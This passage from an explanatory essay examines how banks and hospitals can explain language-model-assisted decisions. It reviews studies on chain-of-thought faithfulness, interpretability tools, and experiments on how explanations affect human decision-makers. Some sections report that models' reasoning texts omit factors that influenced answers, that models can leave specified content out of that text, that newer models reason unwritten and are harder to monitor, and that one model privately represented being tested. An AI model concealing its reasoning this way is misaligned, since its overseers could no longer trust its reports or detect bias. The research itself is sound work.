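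Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is worth spending on the right to an explanation. The most common mistakes can be found and corrected without case workers or questions to the model. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants the record it holds on them, ask whether it is correct and up to date, and rerun the application if it is not.

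## Explaining decisions made with language models

A scorecard uses three facts about the applicant, so a bank can show them to the applicant, correct any that are wrong and repeat the calculation. If the bank instead gives a language model the applicant's whole file, including bank statements, letters and an employee's notes, and the model recommends a refusal, the bank has no short list of features to vary. The file may run to thousands of words. Unlike a scorecard, however, a language model can write out reasons in ordinary English.

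Someone who wants to know why the model recommended a refusal can read the written reasons, examine the model's internal activity, or check the surrounding software's records. The written reasons are by far the easiest to obtain, but people are also most likely to give them too much weight.

### Reasons that the model writes

If an employee asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given, the model produces the explanation from the conversation so far, and nothing ensures that it describes the calculation behind the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum, while another calculated that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method they had found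 inside the network.

A chain of thought is more plausibly faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer, which can then depend on it. But it may leave out other things that influenced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving two language models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for choosing (A) and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. On questions about people, the chains of thought likewise justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

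Newer *reasoning models* are specially trained to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them by adding hints to exam questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint's influence, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail don't guarantee faithfulness.

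Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times across the five kinds of hint below. Young then used another language model to judge whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint.

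| The hint | Reasoning texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

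The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues. A different way of judging the same texts raised the average across models to 82.6%. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so a few of the changed answers may have been due to chance. A bank therefore can't use any of these figures as a measure of how reliable its own model's reasoning about loan files is.

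Young's comparison of reasoning texts with final answers is more directly useful to a bank. In a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a bank keeps only the final answer and bases its letter on it, the letter may omit an influence that is stated in the reasoning text.

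### Tasks that require written reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues replied to the hint experiments in 2025. They argued that the models could have answered those questions without writing anything first, so the text may have only justified an answer the model had already computed. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the model has to write those steps in the text, where people can read them. In experiments with such tasks, reading the text revealed nearly everything the researchers were looking for.

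Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that this is only partly right. They gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult tasks, one of which was to diagnose patients from their symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. To be sure that the model needed its reasoning text, they selected cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one. They then compared how often the model gave that answer with and without a certain fact in the prompt, such as the patient's sex:

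R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains the fact, and p₀ is the probability when it doesn't. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the applicant in 60% of runs if the file mentions a month in hospital and in 45% if it doesn't. Then R is 15/60, so the hospital stay influenced at least a quarter of the refusals. If only 5% of the reasoning texts for those refusals cite the stay as a reason, then it influenced at least 20 of every 100 refusals without being cited.

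In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning texts almost never mentioned either influence. Considering the patient's sex may have been medically sound, since many diseases are more common in one sex, but a doctor who relied on the text would not have known that it influenced the answer.

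Bürger and colleagues explain how a model's written reasoning can leave out a fact that influenced its decision. A model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, yet take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about it. They expect the text to be informative about a fact only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. This makes discrimination harder to detect from the text, because a model can probably take sex, age or a postcode into account in very few steps.

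The method shows that a fact influenced at least a quarter of refusals, but not whether it influenced a particular applicant's refusal.

### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading AI models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

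Developers report the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind describing Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning text is still legible and informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, explains part of the trend. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out the steps, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect.

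Pachocki and colleagues also found that some kinds of training make it easier to control what a reasoning text contains. In the institute's tests, according to 凤凰网, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words. A bank that tells its model never to mention postcodes may therefore get reasoning texts without postcodes, even if postcodes affected the model's recommendations.

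*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning text became more informative and more faithful after training specifically for this purpose. The paper does not establish how well the gains last through further training. A bank that buys access to a finished model also has no say in how the developer trained it.

### True reasons that leave people refused

An explanation can be true without helping the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied cases in which fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact makes the family ineligible. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the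 authority will refuse it again because of the home.

The same could happen to the loan applicant, who has two missed payments and a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. Under the scorecard, one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, because the features contribute to a single total. But suppose the bank refuses anyone with more than one missed payment and anyone with a ratio above 40%. A letter that mentions only the missed payments would be true, but the applicant could spend a year fixing that problem and still be refused because of the ratio. A useful explanation has to mention at least one fact the applicant can change for each separate ground for refusal.

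Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules, three of them for American benefits, into programs and had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations. Because the rules are exact, a program could check whether any change to the facts an explanation cited would reverse the decision. When there were several grounds for a refusal, explanations by the leading commercial models passed this test in 92% to 99% of cases, and those by small open models in 23% to 70%. With four or more separate grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

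Checking whether an explanation's stated reasons are true does little to identify useless explanations. Arunkumar V asked three language models to rate explanations for correctness. The models gave 84% to 89% of them one of the top two marks, and the ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating useful explanations from useless ones. The best of the three models did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, with an AUC of 0.97.

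The remedies differ a lot in how well they work:

- Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference for the three small models tested. When a program made exactly the changes they proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.
- Asking it to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of the weaker open models by between 14 and 61 percentage points.
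- Giving it a complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, raised the three small models to an average of 95%.

The model also needs the rules. Without them, one of the best open models fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. If a language model has no information about a system, its explanations of that system's decisions will mostly be guesswork.

Sometimes no explanation can offer recourse. Someone who is ineligible because of their citizenship, for example, can't do much about it. Under the three sets of benefit rules, this kind of obstacle blocked 45% to 86% of the cases with several grounds. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not shares of real applicants. A good letter should tell people when nothing they can change would help, but Arunkumar V did not test whether the models do this.

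### Following a model's internal activity

Since a model's own account may be incomplete, researchers also try to work out from its internal activity how it arrived at an answer. They did this almost completely for the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock. For a large language model, the most detailed method is an *attribution graph*, which describes how the model produced one particular output:

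1. A program trains a second network to imitate the layers of the original. This network consists of a huge number of components, only a few of which are active at any time. (Researchers call them "features", though they are not inputs.)
2. Researchers label each component by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
3. They run a prompt and record which components are active.
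4. A program computes how much each active component contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. For a single prompt these contributions add up, as the scorecard's terms do in log-odds. Whatever the second network fails to imitate enters the graph as an unexplained remainder.
5. The researchers remove weak connections and group similar components, which leaves a diagram of arrows leading from the prompt to the output.
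6. They test the diagram by suppressing or strengthening a component in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

In Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The graph showed that components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began and influenced how the model built it. A model that chose only one word at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, the second line ended in "habit". When they inserted a component for "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

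This is good evidence of planning, because changing the component changed the line as the graph predicted. But by their own judgement, the researchers got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours and revealed only part of the computation. A loan file is far longer, and a bank may handle thousands a day.

The labels can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active components that both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second component turned out to concern the colour codes programmers use, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

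Goel and colleagues then had a language model pick out the influential component in each of ten groups of similar-looking components. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each component. Giving it information about the later components each one affects and the words each one promotes improved the score to 0.355. So a component labelled "missed payments" may be active while the model processes the applicant's file and still have nothing to do with the refusal.

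### Translating internal activity into text

Other tools describe a model's internal state in words rather than in a diagram. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and the second has to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information about the numbers.

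In an examination of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, a finding that other methods supported. But the training directly rewards only good reconstruction, not whether the descriptions are true or readable. A description could reconstruct the numbers well overall and still contain a false sentence, and that might be the one sentence quoted in a letter to an applicant.

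A related tool, the *Jacobian lens*, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It does this by averaging how strongly small changes at many places in texts affect what follows. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some of these places are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and an improved version works mostly by discarding them.

The leading research teams no longer mainly aim to explain fully how large models work. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on this, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to examine their internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult,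 while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Developers use these tools to look for dangerous behaviour, and even a clue that may be wrong can justify further investigation. A refused applicant needs a correct explanation of one decision, which is a much higher standard.

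### Error bars for findings about the inside

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain where the activity seemed to depend on the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately made the common mistake of testing many places without correcting for how many would pass by luck. Someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant components of a language model at the usual 5% significance level should likewise expect about 50 of them to look relevant.

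*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internal workings of AI models has the same problem. The paper feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model whose parameters are random, so it has learned nothing. Parts of the model's internal activity still correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier can partly predict this from the activity. The classifier's result reveals little about what the model does, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in a sentence. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks with nearly every popular method, including some that intervene in the network.

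The paper proposes treating every explanation of a model's workings as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state exactly what they are estimating, give a margin of error, and repeat the analysis on comparison networks that lack the supposed mechanism. Twenty randomised copies can be enough, because if the real network gives a stronger result than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

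Several incompatible explanations may fit the same model equally well, and a comparison with random networks doesn't solve this problem. One cause is redundancy. If two parts of a network are each sufficient to produce a refusal, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and a careless analyst may conclude that neither matters. Similarly, the family with too many assets and a home of its own would still be refused if only one of those facts changed. Researchers need more varied experiments, such as switching off both parts, rather than larger samples. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them.

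Some researchers object that a network does carry out one particular procedure, and that better methods will find it. The paper argues that even then, the evidence has to single out that procedure, and whether it does is in doubt. This argument is convincing, and it applies to anyone who wants to use such findings for or against an applicant. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses, but explaining a refusal is not exploratory work.

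Experiments on a model's inputs need error bars as well. If the refusal rates of 60% with the hospital stay and 45% without it come from 200 runs each, the difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. With only 20 runs each, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the surrounding software records

A language model in a bank is usually part of a larger system. Other software selects documents, puts passages from them into the prompt, passes the output on and may apply rules to it. The bank can log the exact prompt, the passages, the model's version and settings, the output, any rules applied, and what an employee did next. Unlike the reasoning a model writes out, these records don't depend on the model describing itself correctly.

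A log of the passages is especially useful for showing what the model did not have. If the software left the hospital's letter out of the prompt, the model can't have taken it into account, and the applicant has a strong reason to ask for a new decision. If the letter was in the prompt, the log doesn't show whether it made any difference. To find out, the bank has to remove the letter and run the model again, many times if the output varies. It should also try rewording the letter, in case the wording affected the output rather than the fact itself. These tests require the model version that made the recommendation, so the bank has to plan ahead to keep that version usable in case somebody complains.

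The most useful record comes from a system like the one Leonelli proposes, in which the language model only extracts facts and a readable model draws the conclusion. The bank's log might then show that the language model found two missed payments on specific lines of the applicant's bank statements, that the scorecard calculated 28.9% from this and the other features, and that the limit was 20%. The language model may still have misread a statement, but the applicant can check those lines. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations from the rules that made the decision. The language model can put the reasons into plain English, and a program can check that none is missing.

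### What can go into the letter

How much the bank can truthfully tell the applicant depends on how it used the language model.

| Sentence in the letter | What the bank needs in order to write it |
|---|---|
| "We refused because you have two missed payments and a debt ratio of 45%." | A scorecard or rules that made the decision, or an employee who decided for these reasons |
| "The model had your bank statements but not the letter from the hospital." | A log of the prompt |
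| "Without the second missed payment, the model would usually have recommended a loan." | Repeated runs on the altered file |
| "Your postcode played no part." | Removal of the postcode, and of anything that reveals it, before the model reads the file |
| "The model recommended a refusal mainly because of your missed payments." | Evidence that no current method reliably provides for a long file |

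A language model writes the last sentence most readily, and that sentence is also close to what American and European law require of a lender. A bank that simply follows a language model's recommendation would have to take its reasons from the model's written explanation, which may omit some of them. Repeated runs can show that a particular fact matters, but they don't rank everything in the file. The bank will struggle to show that its letter is accurate, even if its model predicts defaults very well.

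The bank can still use a language model to read documents and draft letters, as long as a scorecard, a set of rules or an employee makes the decision. The bank should then list every separate ground for the refusal in the letter, or at least mention that there are others. If an employee decides after reading the model's recommendation, the bank has to give the employee's reasons, and copying the model's reasoning into the letter would not make it the employee's own.

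A hospital is in a somewhat easier position when a doctor makes the diagnosis. In its letter to the patient, it can give the test results and explain why they point to the disease. It can also say that a language model suggested the diagnosis, and state which records the model had and how often its suggestions were right for similar patients. It can't present the model's reasoning text as the cause of the suggestion, or assure a woman that her sex made no difference just because the text doesn't mention it. If the doctor followed the suggestion only because the model is usually right, the hospital has to give that as the reason.

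## Measuring what explanations do for the people who use them

People often argue that explanations make human oversight work, because a doctor or loan officer who knows why a model gave an output can catch its mistakes. Buijsman's case against relying on accuracy alone depends partly on this argument. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on how people respond to explanations, and the explanations have mostly improved decisions much less than the argument suggests.

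### Separating the explanation from the advice

A complete experiment has four conditions:

1. A person decides alone.
2. The AI system decides alone.
3. A person decides after receiving the system's recommendation.
4. A person decides after receiving the recommendation and an explanation of it.

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who received a recommendation with an explanation to people who received the same recommendation without one. Comparing the first group with people who had no help shows whether the recommendation and explanation are useful together, and comparing it with the system alone shows whether the person adds anything.

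*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a map also highlighted the pixels behind the prediction. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the other 0.8 could be chance. A developer could still truthfully say that explainable AI had raised accuracy by 6 points. The neurosurgeons also went through the conditions in the order listed, so some of the gain may come from practice.

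Even the right comparison can mislead if it counts only correct decisions. Suppose a bank's model gives loan officers 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Without explanations, the officers follow 80% of the right recommendations and reject 40% of the wrong ones, making 720 + 40 = 760 correct decisions. Explanations make them more likely to follow a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. They now follow 88% of the right recommendations but reject only 32% of the wrong ones, making 792 + 32 = 824 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by 6.4 percentage points, although the officers catch fewer errors. If only half of the recommendations had been right, the same change in behaviour would have left accuracy unchanged at 60%.

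Researchers distinguish *over-reliance*, following wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, ignoring right advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose measuring the two separately. People decide once before they get the advice and once after. The first measure is how often people switch when their initial decision was wrong and the advice is right. The second is how often they keep their decision when it was right and the advice is wrong. An explanation that only increases trust will raise the first figure and lower the second.

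Some experiments can't show whether explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper, so anything that made people trust the system more would have raised their accuracy.

### Clinicians and a biased model

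Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 that tested good and bad advice. They showed 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, and for three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image explanation highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

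| What the clinicians had | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the ordinary model's benefit, and the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. That recovery could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit from explanations, but hospitals can't count on one based on this result.

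According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from this clue, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area, realise that it had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* recorded where intensive-care doctors looked as they assessed six simulated sepsis patients, using a mannequin and a bedside nurse played by an experimenter. The doctors received safe or unsafe treatment recommendations with explanations. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they did not look longer at the explanations for the unsafe ones. How useful they said the explanations were had little relation to how much they looked at them,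 so asking users is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

Results with written reasoning look better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly divided 101 physicians into four groups, who diagnosed radiology cases with no AI, with a language model's plain answer, with a list of competing diagnoses, or with the model's chain of thought. Those who read the chain of thought diagnosed most accurately. The comparison with those who got only the answer matters most, but it is imprecise because each group had only 23 to 30 physicians.

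### The average over many experiments

To combine experiments with different tasks, researchers express each result as a standardised difference:

g = (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / standard deviation of people's scores

If loan officers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one officer to another, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. People did better with explained recommendations than with no help, by 0.52. Compared with unexplained recommendations, the gain was only 0.09, or roughly 1 point for the loan officers. Even 0.09 is probably too high, since the difference was 0.05, which could be chance, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. No type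 of explanation did significantly better than the others. The estimates were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

These averages include both cases where explanations helped and cases where they did harm. Haag cites an investment experiment by Kevin Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed information, sometimes for the worse.

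*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system, by 0.23. Whether the system explained its output made no significant difference to either result.

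Whether people or the system did better alone mattered much more. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. Where the system did better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the system 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% and the system 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the system at the wrong moments.

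Formulas usually predict better than experts, so a loan officer who can overrule the bank's scorecard will probably make predictions of default less accurate on average, whether or not the officer sees an explanation. The officer is more useful for things the scorecard can't do, such as noticing that a missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from ordinary work. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 papers on experiments with users. Most were online experiments, many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, and only a small portion measured how well people did the task. Researchers often overlooked whether people detected errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for people working with AI, but they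 usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how explanations affect people who use them at work for years, such as loan officers.

### Good advice that people ignore

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied professionals who received advice of varying quality. In the study, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick people with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested everyone's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, some had a system that was right about 75% of the time, and some had one that was right about 85% of the time. A further group got perfect recommendations as a benchmark, and no group got explanations.

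Recruiters with the weaker system spent more time on the applications, followed its advice less automatically and made more accurate assessments than those with the better one. Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain how a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that checking an application always reveals the truth, but takes effort that the recruiter values at a tenth of a correct decision. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system's advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter checks advice that is 85% likely to be right and always decides correctly, but accepts advice that is 95% likely to be right without checking and makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

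In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts this finding. By his reading, the recruiters' yes-or-no decisions were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The two groups with AI differed clearly only on a measure that included the recruiters' confidence, and there only just. One group had also read that its system had performed "well" and the other that its system had performed "very well", so the wording may have caused the difference.

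Collins's main objection is that the better system alone would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters using it were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have replaced at least 10 or 11 correct recommendations in every 100 with wrong decisions. This under-reliance reduced accuracy far more than the inattention the experiment is known for. Making recruiters more suspicious might have made the under-reliance worse.

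Explanations that increase trust may help people who ignore an AI system's good advice, but they are dangerous for people who already follow all of its advice. An organisation therefore has to know whether its staff rely on the system too little or too much before it chooses a remedy.

### Designs that help people catch errors

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

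Features that give people something to check have done better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied a language model's answers in a large experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations tended to trust the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

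*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help because they seldom let people verify the recommendation. A list of feature weights shows a loan officer what the model relied on, but not whether the result is right. If the explanation instead links to the two lines of a bank statement that the model counted as missed payments, the officer can check them in a minute and may notice that the name on one of them is wrong.

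Other designs have had mixed results:

- *Counterfactual explanations.* Reinhard and colleagues cite an experiment in which these reduced over-reliance among both experts and laypeople, although Haag found no average gain in accuracy.
- *Confidence scores.* In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people who classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores helped people resist wrong advice. They also made people reject more of the right advice.
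- *Warnings and friction.* *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three interventions, which included warnings and features that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. All three reduced over-reliance in some cases but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some people even became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the model.
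- *Readable models.* Reinhard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who could predict a readable model's output still failed to spot its errors, because they had too much information to take in. The bank's scorecard has only three features, but this is a warning about larger ones.

The most promising finding is that people given explanations worked better with a system when they also learned the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, only ten of which included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and system did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, but when they had both, it did better by 0.3. One plausible reason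 is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to come with wrong advice.

The positive figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Banks also find feedback hard to provide, since a default may come years later and a refused loan has no outcome. A bank could train officers on old loans, but only on those it granted.

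### When the explanation goes to the person affected

An explanation can also affect whether people intend to appeal a decision against them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

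If an explanation persuades someone not to appeal a correct ruling, that person saves the cost of a hopeless appeal and may find the loss easier to accept. But if the ruling is wrong, an appeal is often the only way to correct it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong and half of all losing parties appeal, so that 50 wrong rulings reach a higher court. If explanations cut the appeal rate from 50% to 40% regardless of whether the ruling is right, there are 90 fewer hopeless appeals, but 10 more wrong rulings stand.

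The explanations would do no such damage if they mainly discouraged people whose rulings were right, but the reported results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones. A general account of how an AI system works can't help people judge whether their own ruling is correct, because it contains nothing about their case. Worryingly, it still produced about 86% of the drop that the more specific explanation did (0.80 points against 0.93). In the study, explanations built trust mostly by making people feel respected. Courts should treat people with respect, but feeling respected is not evidence that a ruling is right.

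These results show only what people said they would do in an imagined case. Someone facing a real prison sentence or eviction may appeal whatever the letter contains. Still, the results give institutions a motive to write soothing explanations, since fewer appeals save money. A bank could write that its model "carefully considers your payment history and financial commitments", and the applicant might well accept the refusal. Listing the two missed payments with their dates would make a justified challenge more likely.

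### Testing an explanation before relying on it

A bank that wants to count explanations as a safeguard can test them on its own staff:

1. It collects files for which the right answer is known. The best candidates are errors in the record, because a document can prove them. The bank can plant someone else's missed payment in a copy of a file, along with the document that reveals the mistake.
2. It randomly assigns some officers to receive the model's recommendation and others to receive the recommendation with an explanation. A third group without recommendations shows how many errors officers would find anyway.
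3. It counts separately how often officers catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.
4. It repeats the test after some months of normal use, when the novelty has worn off.

For such a test, the bank needs nearly 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in caught errors from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each officer handles many of them. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, that means about 3,900 files per group. Planting errors in half of the files would save time, but officers who find so many mistakes will look harder than usual. The bank could instead mix a few files with planted errors into normal work, as long as no real applicant's case depends on them. This is slower but more realistic.

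To test whether a refusal letter helps people find errors, the bank can give volunteers the true facts about an invented applicant together with a letter, and base half of the letters on a faulty record. If 50% of the volunteers would challenge the refusal whether or not the record is faulty, the letter is useless for finding errors. If 70% would challenge the faulty refusals and 20% would challenge the others, it works well. Once the letter is in use, the bank should also check a random sample of refusals in full, including those nobody challenged. If complaints fall after a change of wording but the sample contains as many errors as before, the new wording is making people more likely to accept mistakes.
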